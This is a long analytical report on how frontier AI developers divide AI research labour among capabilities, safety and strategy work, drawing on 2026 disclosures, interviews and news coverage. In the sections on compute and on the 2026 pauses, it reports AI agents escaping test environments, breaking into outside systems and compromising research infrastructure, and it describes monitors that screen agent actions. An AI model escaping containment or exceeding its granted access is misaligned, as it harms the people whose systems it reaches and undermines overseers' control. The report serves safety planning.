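# Research attention to strategy during an intelligence explosion

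## The intelligence explosion, strategy research and the choice to be made

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities advance far faster than before. The term goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than people can. Its successor could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control.

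The argument does not specify how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long each round would take. These two quantities determine whether the result is an explosion or gradual progress, and most later work is an attempt to estimate them.

### The software feedback loop

Current versions of the argument start with an AI system more modest than Good's machine, one that can do the job of the people who build AI systems. Such a system could design better chips, run the factories that make them, or improve the software, meaning the training algorithms, data and other methods that turn a given stock of chips into a capable model. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, gives reasons to expect software to come first. The work is entirely virtual, and the developers (the companies that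 train the most capable models) already hold the data on how their own staff do it. New ideas also produce results sooner in software, since training a new leading model takes about three months, while a new chip technology takes many months to reach production and a new factory takes years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time taken by one cycle of improvement its "generation time", a term that also applies to epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

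In the software feedback loop, AI systems do research on how to train AI systems. The research yields a better or cheaper model, which the developer puts to work on the research almost at once, so the next round has more or better researchers. The loop needs no new hardware.

Whether AI-driven progress in AI speeds up or fades depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) model this in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.) If AI does all the research, research labour grows in proportion to software quality, A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A raised to the power λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how fast the remaining ideas get harder to find. Each improvement makes the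 next one come sooner if λ is larger than β, but progress fades if λ is smaller. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r, so the threshold between the two outcomes is r = 1.

Averages from earlier work by Ho and Whitfill put λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, the second takes 3.4 months, and the third takes 2.6. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as today.

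That conclusion relies heavily on two numbers. The 90% ranges for r extend below 1 in two of the three subfields that Ho and Whitfill studied. Their data also come from years when developers were buying far more compute (computing hardware), so some of the apparent software progress may be due to the added hardware. Chan and colleagues leave limits on compute and data out of the calculation, though they discuss both at length, along with long training runs and tasks that are hard to automate. Using similar evidence, Forethought estimated a roughly 50% chance that the software loop would accelerate on its own, before allowing for human obstacles such as regulation or war.

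### How far the experts disagree

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held a day-and-a-half closed-door meeting of AI company researchers, policy experts, academics and forecasters. Toner, Beers and colleagues wrote up the results in *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026). Participants with strong views were split between those who expected rapid progress to very advanced systems and those who expected progress to level off much earlier.

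People kept talking past each other, and Toner and colleagues traced this to different mental pictures of how automation works. In the "explosion" picture, AI first makes research perhaps 20% more productive, then ten times, then a hundred and a thousand, and the growing speed clears each bottleneck soon after it appears. In the "fizzle" picture, AI automates research in the same way, but the extra research yields too little to keep the process going. Another possibility follows Amdahl's law from computer science, which says that the parts of a process you can't speed up end up limiting the pace of the whole. AI might write all the code and run all the experiments while people still have to think up the research programmes. In the "expanding pie" picture, people keep discovering new kinds of work that progress requires and AI can't yet do, so they stay central even if progress is very fast.

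The disagreement persists because each side can explain the other's evidence. When people who expect a plateau point to models struggling to use a mouse and keyboard, the other side replies that the software tools are clumsy and will soon improve. People who expect an explosion cite the growing share of tasks that AI can do, but skeptics respond that these were the easy tasks, with clear instructions and measures of success. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the matter in advance.

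Later events have more or less confirmed them. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR, an evaluation organisation, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic had made two years' worth of benchmark progress in one, mostly thanks to AI help with coding. Yet six weeks earlier, Naam (2026) still argued the sceptic's case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. Chan and colleagues take a middle position on timing. They think the productivity gains are not yet large enough for progress to sustain itself, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

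Researchers' views also seem to depend on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more doubtful about explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company staff know more about the work, but they also have more reason to believe in it. Even so, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Despite their differences, the CSET participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and warrants preparation now, which is a sufficient basis for planning research.

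### Three uses of AI labour

If AI systems can do research, someone has to decide which research they do. "AI labour" here means the research and other work that AI systems do, and three uses of it are relevant below.

Capability research makes AI systems more capable, for example by finding training algorithms that produce a better model with the same chips. It also includes building training environments, the simulated tasks on which future models practise. At the CSET workshop, an employee of a leading company described using internal AI tools to build around a thousand new ones.

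Technical safety research is work on making AI systems do what people intend and detecting when they don't. An AI system doing this research might build a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity, so that the developer can shut down a dangerous conversation. It might also work on control, which means designing ways to get useful work out of a model that could be trying to sabotage that work.

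BlueDot Impact's *AI strategy careers* describes strategy research as trying to figure out what will happen with AI and what companies, governments and others should do in response. One question, from the essay *Which questions can't we punt?*, is which of society's checks and balances will stop working once AI does much of the work of government and business. Another is whether governments should limit how fast a company may scale up automated AI research, and how to write such a rule so that a government can't use it to hold back every company except one it favours. In this report, strategy includes governance questions like this one.

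Capability research and technical safety research partly overlap, since a model that follows instructions better is also a better product. Strategy research is easier to distinguish from both, but it is also easier to forget. A company could spend an enormous safety budget on a hundred thousand AI agents working to make its next model honest, and assign none to study whether the world is ready for that model, who should command it, or what a rival government will do on hearing of it.

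Success at the safety work wouldn't answer the strategy questions either. Operators could use a model that reliably obeys them to seize power. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more generally that being ready for very advanced AI takes more than alignment, which means making sure the AI does what people intend.

### Crunch time, and why compute forces a choice

These decisions would matter most in the short period after AI speeds up AI research and before AI is too powerful to control. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2024, called this period "crunch time" in an interview with 80,000 Hours and guessed that it might last about 12 months by default.

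This is a guess, and Cotra also spoke of six months and of 18. It is faster than the pace implied by Chan and colleagues' numbers, under which software quality would double fewer than four times in the first 12 months after full automation. That is about as much progress as the present pace would bring in a year and a half. At least part of the gap arises because Chan and colleagues start from today's speed, whereas a developer that had just added millions of AI researchers to its few thousand human ones would presumably start much faster.

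Cotra's proposal for crunch time is to redirect as much AI labour as possible from capability research to protective work, including technical safety, better collective decision-making and practical defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. The proposal works only if people can tell when crunch time has begun and if it lasts for months. If AI went from useful to uncontrollable in days or weeks, there would be no time to redirect the labour. Cotra would much rather the transition took ten or twenty years, but thinks the redirection would be worth doing at either speed.

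Even with millions of AI researchers, a developer couldn't do everything at once, because they would all share a limited supply of chips. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of this workforce from OpenAI's compute, which is enough to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). A model uses around 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day, so this compute could supply the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's do. Chips being used for research on constitutional law can't be used at the same time for research on training algorithms. Capability research also needs chips both to run the AI researchers and to run their experiments.

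In ten of the 25 interviews that Field and colleagues held, researchers raised the trade-off between using limited compute for internal research and selling it to outsiders. One estimated that $100,000 of compute might do AI research that would cost $1,000,000 in salaries. Cotra expects this trade-off to affect any charity or government that tries to buy AI labour during crunch time, because the seller could instead use the compute to train a more powerful model. If a leading company diverts its chips and its competitors do not, it also risks letting one of them catch up.

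Strategy research wouldn't need a large share of the 20 million full-time researchers. One per cent would be 200,000, far more than the field has now. But even they would have to be diverted from work that the developer may value more.

The few people who do strategy research today must therefore choose what to work on. *Which questions can't we punt?* points out that they have more open questions than time. The essay concentrates on the early period, from now until a month or two after the world's capacity for strategy research reaches 100 times today's. It gives an "eyeballed guess" of about five years until then, with a range from 1.5 to 15. If capacity grows on that scale, much of what a human researcher could add today will soon be worth very little, so it makes sense to defer, or "punt", whatever can wait.

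The help may not come, though. One reader's reply beneath the essay listed possible reasons: the explosion might happen inside a company that never does this kind of work, the necessary kind of thinking might improve more slowly than the rest, or the answers might matter earlier than anyone expected. If someone spends 2027 studying how nations should divide up outer space, AI systems may redo the work in a week. But leaving the courts and elections for later means relying on a developer to assign its AI systems to the question when every chip has a more profitable use.

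## Measuring where developers' AI labour goes now

A forecast of how developers will divide AI labour has to start from how they divide it today. That requires knowing how much research AI systems already do, and how much of it goes to capabilities, technical safety and strategy. Public benchmarks can't supply either number. They show what a model can do, but *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, points out that they don't show how much the model speeds up work inside the company that made it. Outsiders depend on developers for that information, and in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures.

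### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* came out on 17 September. It covers how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) its model Claude performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute.

For the first of these, Anthropic needed a list of what its researchers do. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how it made one. Anthropic sampled its internal work records from July 2026, including Slack messages, and extracted about 15,000 tasks. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 types, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude then investigated how people carry out each type of task and how much AI is involved, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated each type was.

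Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, proposed the levels in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). They run from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves.

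By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D. It reached at least level 3 on more than 90% and level 5 on none. The share at level 3 or above includes the 26% that Claude led, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. In February, Claude had led "none" of the work according to the Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic’s Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies*, and less than 1% according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. On either figure, a forecaster's baseline from February would have been out of date by the summer.

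There are reasons to be cautious about the 26% figure. Claude was rating its own contribution, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate AI work. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". A reader's comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that measuring the fraction of work done by AI ignores how having AI changes which work a company does. If a company uses Claude to build a hundred small dashboards that it would never have paid an engineer to build, the AI-led share goes up even though people are doing as much of the core research as before.

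Anthropic also reported that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform alone. This gives some idea of scale, but an agent isn't a unit of research the way a full-time employee roughly is.

OpenAI used a different unit, the "agent-workday", which is eight hours of agent runtime, including the runtime of any sub-agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that this equals 24.8 hours of agent runtime for each eight-hour human day. Before June, total agent runtime was lower than total human working time.

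The *Fortune* article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the 3.1 as days of research output, but the figure measures running time. An agent that spends six hours stuck on a bug adds three quarters of a workday to it. The agents also still need a good deal of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

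Use of the agents is very uneven too. The median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI work a day at the prices customers pay, while researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. So how OpenAI's AI labour is divided depends heavily on what a fairly small group of people are working on. OpenAI doesn't break its figures down by safety and capability research, so it isn't possible to work out from them how much AI labour goes to each.

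### What the 6% and the 12% cover

Anthropic's compute figures come closest to showing directly where a developer's AI labour goes. Anthropic tracks compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to the announcement quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). In a sample week, 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety. Within the part of that R&D carried out by AI, about 12% of the compute went to safety.

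Between 6 and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety work, which includes research as well as monitoring. The Reuters account in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, refers to safety work, and Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists alignment, evaluation, and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) as parts of it. Several news outlets wrongly described the figure as "safety monitoring", including Bloomberg, in Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, and Scripps News. The figure leaves out one large kind of monitoring, because 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic excluded the compute that runs its safety classifiers, the models that screen for misuse.

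The 6% and 12% figures are shares of different totals, so they are not the two ends of a range. Neither total is all of Anthropic's compute, since a developer also uses chips to serve customers. If a company used half its compute to serve customers, 6% of the remaining half would be 3% of the whole.

The 12% is the better starting point for forecasting AI labour because it concerns research that AI carries out. It would correspond to about 3,600 of the 30,000 agents, under the crude assumptions that every agent used the same amount of compute and that the July proportions still held in August.

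The two percentages also imply that AI-run research used at most about half of Anthropic's R&D compute. If it had used more, the 12% of it that went to safety would have exceeded 6% of the total. If it used a quarter, the safety share of the remaining compute was about 4%.

One likely reason AI-run research leans more towards safety than the rest is that large training experiments use an enormous number of chips and mostly serve capability research, which lowers safety's overall share of compute. Anthropic notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, and that some of it relies more on human expertise. Safety research can therefore have a low share of compute but a higher share of people's time, and neither percentage measures total effort.

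A single week is also a short sample, and allocations can change quickly, as OpenAI's did that summer. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down part of its training system and later restored it with tighter restrictions. Between then and 6 August, most of the compute in reinforcement-learning experiments on its Astra-class models, its most advanced at the time, went to testing safety and security improvements. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.) Measuring only those experiments during that period would have overstated how much of OpenAI's research usually goes to safety.

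On 7 August OpenAI imposed further restrictions on Astra, and over the following week the compute going to Astra-class work fell by another 59.2%. Compute for other classes of model rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Researchers seem to have moved their experiments to models that the new rules didn't cover. A baseline built from one model or project would have shown a sharp slowdown, so a baseline needs to cover all of the developer's chips over months.

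Nobody outside the companies can assemble such a baseline at present. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore et al., 2026), a paper published in October 2026 by the research institute RAND, found no systematic reporting on how far companies have automated AI research, how much compute they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. Anthropic's disclosure a month earlier does not really contradict this, because it is a prototype from one company using its own method, and outsiders still have to bound the compute for AI-run research with arithmetic like that above. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), a *TIME* article also from October, still described a report on companies' efforts to build self-improving AI as "a rare look".

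Even a developer that wants to be open has reasons to hold back detail. When Anthropic let METR study its internal data, it redacted much of the resulting report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, explained in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the causes of the company's speed-up were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. A full breakdown of AI labour by project would raise the same worry.

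### Counting publications instead

Outsiders without internal data can look at what the companies publish. Finke did this for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collecting the titles and dates of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index, which starts only in 2023. Gemini, an AI model, read each title and assigned probabilities that the publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no, then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the chance that a publication was about safety had changed over time.

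The trends ran against the companies' reputations. OpenAI's safety share was rising and DeepMind's was rising slightly, while Anthropic's showed what Finke calls a "very robust" downward trend. Finke suggests that people judging OpenAI and Anthropic on their output alone might rank them equally. But the companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did, so the data can't support much of a ranking.

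There are bigger problems than the sample size. One commenter pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program hadn't searched. Finke accepted the point and planned a second version. The omission would make Anthropic's safety share look too low, and if the company moved more of its safety posts there over time, it could produce a downward trend without any change in the research. DeepMind poses a different problem because it does a lot of scientific work unrelated to its leading language models and is free to publish it.

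The most damaging objection is that developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. Another commenter argued that the important quantity is the fraction of work on leading language models that goes to safety, and that it can't be measured from public data. Finke had expected developers to publish at least the successful results after about six months. If the commenter is right, outsiders see much of the safety research but very little of the capability research, so the safety share of publications will tend to overstate the safety share of the work. It's hard to know by how much, because the missing Anthropic posts have the opposite effect.

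Finke's method also counts each publication as one, whether it reports a week's work or a year's. Finke proposes weighting papers by the number of authors, which would help, but author counts become less informative as agents do more of the work. Publication counts may be useful for noticing that a company has stopped talking about a subject, but they are no basis for estimating its AI labour.

### Deciding what counts as safety, and where strategy goes

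With better access, research would still be hard to classify, because safety and capability work overlap. When compute served both aims equally, Anthropic counted it as capability research, which is one reason it calls its percentages conservative.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, recommend a stricter rule. They would count a workload as capability research if it had any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also served safety, though they admit that they can't give a precise definition. Strictness suits their aim of verifying that companies are keeping to a slowdown, since a company could otherwise hide capability research under a safety label. But the rule is a poor way to measure safety effort, because applying it to Anthropic would presumably lower the 6% even if the research stayed the same.

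A forecaster can avoid choosing between the two by listing mixed work separately. If mixed work took up another 10% of Anthropic's compute for AI-run research, the safety share would be between 12 and 22%, depending on how much of the mixed work one credits to safety. That range is wide, but a forecaster who starts from 12% alone is implicitly counting none of the mixed work as safety.

The percentages depend on what counts as AI R&D, and people disagree about that. Toner and colleagues define it as work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, whereas *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes safety and security research. Pure safety research isn't part of AI R&D under the narrower definition, so Anthropic's figures make sense only under the broader one.

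Monitoring should also be counted separately. At Anthropic, an online monitor checks every agent's action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviews the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which around 50 reach a person. This AI labour makes the company safer, but it isn't research into how to build a safer model.

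The distinction matters for forecasting because a developer that doubled its capability agents and monitored them just as closely would need about twice as much monitoring. If that increase were counted as safety research, the safety share could look healthy even if the amount of actual research had not grown. Dean and Larsen sensibly put the classifiers that check for misuse in a separate category from R&D.

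Strategy research has no category of its own, and no developer reports what share of its AI labour goes to it. Epoch AI's proposal, which contains the scale that Anthropic borrowed, also divides research tasks by stage: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Writing code for a new training algorithm and writing code for a lie detector both count as "building". OpenAI sorted its agents' output by these stages and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This figure doesn't measure strategy research, because the planning is about which experiments to run and where to put resources, rather than questions such as what a government should do about advanced AI.

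Some strategy research presumably goes on inside the companies. The Anthropic Institute, which Anthropic (2026) announced in March, was set up to study the challenges that powerful AI will pose to societies, and the September measurements appeared in its section of the company's website. Working out how the public could track the pace of AI development is arguably strategy research. If Claude helped with the analysis, none of the published categories obviously covers that work.

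Compute would be a bad measure of this work anyway, because an agent studying how to write a treaty mostly reads and reasons, and doesn't need to train anything. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose measures that could fit better, such as the number of researchers on each kind of work, how they spend their time, and surveys of staff. They suggest using surveys to compare how much AI speeds up safety and capability research, since they found little evidence on whether safety teams gain as much from it as other teams do. The same surveys could also cover strategy. However, it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind, according to METR research cited in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

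For now, anyone forecasting the strategy share has to start from a guess. Recording that guess separately, with a wide range, is better than including strategy in the 12%. Otherwise, a rise in automated interpretability research would look like progress on how to keep courts and elections working, even though it may contribute nothing to that.

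## Forecasting how developers will divide AI labour

Anthropic's 6% safety share is from one week in July 2026, but planning depends on the share during crunch time, which Cotra expects to be much lower. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Cotra imagined a developer with AI labour equal to 100,000 very smart people and guessed that perhaps 100 would work on safety. That might still be more safety labour than the company had before, but it would be small relative to the pace of capabilities progress.

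OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI to help make later AI safe. Cotra thinks this would most likely fail because the companies didn't redirect enough labour to it, rather than because alignment turned out to be too hard. None of the plans includes a figure for how much AI or human labour will go to safety, so a company with 100,000 AI researchers could follow its plan by assigning either 100 or 50,000 of them to safety.

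Cotra recorded the interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (80000_Hours, 2026), in October 2025, nine months before the week that Anthropic sampled. If the developer divided its AI labour in the same proportion as Anthropic's research compute that week, about 6,000 of the 100,000 would be working on safety. To reach Cotra's figure of 100, that share would have to fall sixtyfold, or the developer would have to start from a much lower one. Her figure is probably a better guide to how bad things could get than to the most likely outcome.

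### The pull of capability research

The leading developers have rivals close behind them. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Cotra expects the top few companies to be within about a month of each other when crunch time begins.

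Faster research makes these gaps more dangerous for the leader. Suppose two companies can both do research at ten times today's pace, and one leads by what would now be four months of work. If the leader moved all its AI labour to safety, the follower would catch up in about 12 days. Cotra adds that when growth is accelerating, whoever reaches each milestone first tends to pull further ahead, so a company that lost the lead might not get it back. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reports that Anthropic would slow or pause its development if its global competitors verifiably did the same, a position that includes no plan to slow down alone.

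A company may also see more value in using compute for the next training run than for safety research today, because a better model would speed up all its later work, including safety work. OpenAI defends the goal of automating AI research with a version of this argument, saying that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. The argument has some merit, but it will apply just as well next month and the month after, so a company that accepts it can keep putting off safety work until the models are too powerful to control. Dean and Larsen's invented but plausible example of an unrestrained company gives 66% of all compute to capability research.

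Capability work also gets quick feedback. An agent that changes a training algorithm can run an experiment and see whether the score went up. Cotra expects AI to be best at tasks where someone can soon recognise success, because developers can train models on that signal. Managers have a similar reason to assign additional agents to such tasks. This puts strategy research at a much greater disadvantage than technical safety. Much technical safety work resembles ordinary machine-learning research, and Cotra's friends in the field already get large speed-ups from AI, but no quick experiment can show whether a proposed treaty would work.

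Finally, big organisations change direction slowly. If a developer sets its compute budget every quarter and crunch time lasts 12 months, it gets about four chances to change the allocation, and it could lose one or two of them to arguments about whether crunch time has started. Cotra therefore wants developers to raise the safety share in steps as their models improve, so that the final jump isn't enormous.

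### What happened to OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it never received anything close to the promised amount. It got a much smaller allocation in the regular quarterly budget, and senior staff routinely refused its requests for extra compute between budgets. *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2%.

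The wording left plenty of room for this. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the end. The promise also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Even on the most generous reading, if the company's total compute had tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 stock would have been less than 1% of the total after three years. OpenAI could have kept its word in full and still ended up with a share closer to Cotra's forecast than to the headline. (It has since maintained that it is upholding the commitment.)

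Kahn's sources disagreed about why the team was short of compute. Five said that its access got worse after November 2023, when its co-leader Ilya Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another source said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The first account would mean that OpenAI's safety share depended on one person's standing in the company, and the second that the pledge never governed the budget. Either would be a reason to doubt forecasts that rely on what developers say they'll do.

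This is only one case, from a time when AI did little of the research and the dangers that Superalignment studied seemed years away. OpenAI behaved differently in 2026, when it faced dangers that were already present.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then barred its most advanced models from any job on its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research, and moved safety and alignment work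 to new, more secure systems first.

A second pause came in September, after an agent in a supposedly offline training environment reached an outside chatbot. The pause covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models and lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company had also used a vast amount of compute to run agents that searched its training environments for weaknesses, and that they found some in almost every service still connected to the outside.

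OpenAI did this at a bad time commercially. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion in the second quarter, on revenue of $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's revenue was above $11.5 billion. Anthropic wasn't stopping, and told reporters in August that it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. So the strong version of the competitive argument, that no developer will ever hold back while its rivals keep going, is false. The claim that big companies can't change direction quickly also looks weaker, since OpenAI rearranged much of its research within weeks.

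But a pause in capability research doesn't necessarily move AI labour into safety research, let alone strategy. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, most of the freed compute went to extra work on other models. The new monitoring system takes roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors (the compute used to run models rather than train them). The 2023 pledge was for the same percentage of a different total, and this time OpenAI found the compute within weeks. Monitoring protects the company from agents it is running now, whereas Superalignment was preparing for systems that didn't yet exist.

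Both pauses also followed breaches that OpenAI could hardly ignore, and skeptics quoted by 刘 noted that outsiders couldn't tell a safety pause from an excuse for a disappointing training run. A pause without an incident would be stronger evidence, and Anthropic may have made one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for new advanced models by six weeks, and said it decided this independently of any security incident. For this forecast, the delay itself matters less than how Anthropic used the compute in the meantime.

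### Other reasons to expect more strategy research

Developers need good decisions for their own sake. During an intelligence explosion, a company would have to judge whether to release a model, whether a rival's claims were real, and how a government would react to either. With a mistake, it could lose billions of dollars or control of its own technology. Help with these decisions would take a small share of its AI labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's compute could supply the equivalent of 20 million full-time workers, and 1,000 strategy researchers would be 0.005% of them. Even Cotra's 0.1%, applied to the same workforce, would be 20,000.

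Tools for strategic thinking are also fairly obvious things to build. A reply in the discussion beneath *Which questions can't we punt?* defends the essay by arguing that current or near-term AI could already power such tools, and that enough people will want them for the work to be under way before AI's most radical effects arrive. The reply compares this to people before the industrial revolution correctly predicting that humanity would be far better able to think about space strategy by the time anyone went to the moon.

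According to the same reply, it is reasonable to be more than 90% confident that people will do such work once it has become very easy. The reader who disagrees thinks 90% is hard to reach for almost any important question, because the analysis has to be ready before the question must be settled. I think the reader's view is the better one for planning. People had centuries of notice before the moon landings, but they might have only a year in crunch time. If the work becomes easy in month ten, it will be of little use for a decision made in month three.

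Followers can copy a leader's gains by hiring its staff, stealing its secrets, or training their own models on the outputs of the leader's models (distillation). If most of an advance leaks within months, the leader gains less from each extra unit of capability research, so it loses less by diverting some labour to safety. This effect is limited because a leader can keep its best models private, and because a follower that copies quickly can also overtake it. The net effect on the safety share could go either way, so I wouldn't move a forecast much because of it.

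### Strategy for the developer and strategy for everyone

These arguments mostly support a forecast that developers will do some kind of strategy research, and are much weaker evidence about whose problems it will address.

Private strategy serves a developer's own position. It includes deciding when to release a product, how to get more chips, and which regulations to oppose. Public-interest strategy serves people in general, for example by working out how to stop the head of an AI company from using its models to seize power. The same model could do both, and much of the reasoning would be similar.

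Developers have much less incentive to fund research that mostly benefits others. Suppose a study of how courts could supervise AI-run government agencies costs a developer $1 million in compute. It is worth $500 million to the country but only $200,000 to the developer, which gets a slightly more stable place to do business. A company that counts only its own gains won't pay for that study, but it will pay for a $1 million study of a competitor's release plans that brings in $5 million. Economists call the first study a public good, and markets tend to supply too little of those. Cotra makes a similar point about AI labour in general: its obvious commercial use is in products that people want to buy, and people don't currently spend much on biodefence or moral philosophy.

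Some public-interest research would also harm the developer that paid for it. Its conclusion might be that the company should be smaller, or that a regulator should be able to switch off the company's training runs. Cotra mentions the extreme case of a company using its AI labour to build power that could rival a government's. That company would need a lot of strategy research, all of it private, and more of it would make everyone else worse off.

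Developers do publish some strategy meant for everyone. OpenAI has said that it will advocate for international approaches to deciding when and how AI development should slow or stop. On 30 November 2026 it also proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be careful without falling behind competitors. Such standards could be very good for the public, but they are also the sort of public-interest strategy that a developer has private reasons to produce.

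In an interview with Tom's Hardware, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute said that many of the companies' views on safety are sincerely held but that commercial considerations matter a great deal. That seems about right. If so, developers will probably put AI labour into public questions where their interests coincide with everyone else's, such as shared safety standards and defences against cyberattacks. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Pachocki wrote that AI for defence would be a primary focus of OpenAI's deployment efforts. Developers will probably put much less AI labour into questions where a good answer would reduce their power or cost them money.

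### What the interviewed researchers expect

In interviews published in March 2026, Field and colleagues asked 25 researchers whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research, but not how developers would divide AI labour. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected a public release, and six gave a mixed answer, such as that companies would sell weaker versions. The paper also reports a higher count, 17 of the 25, for the looser expectation that advanced coding and research systems will be increasingly reserved for companies or governments.

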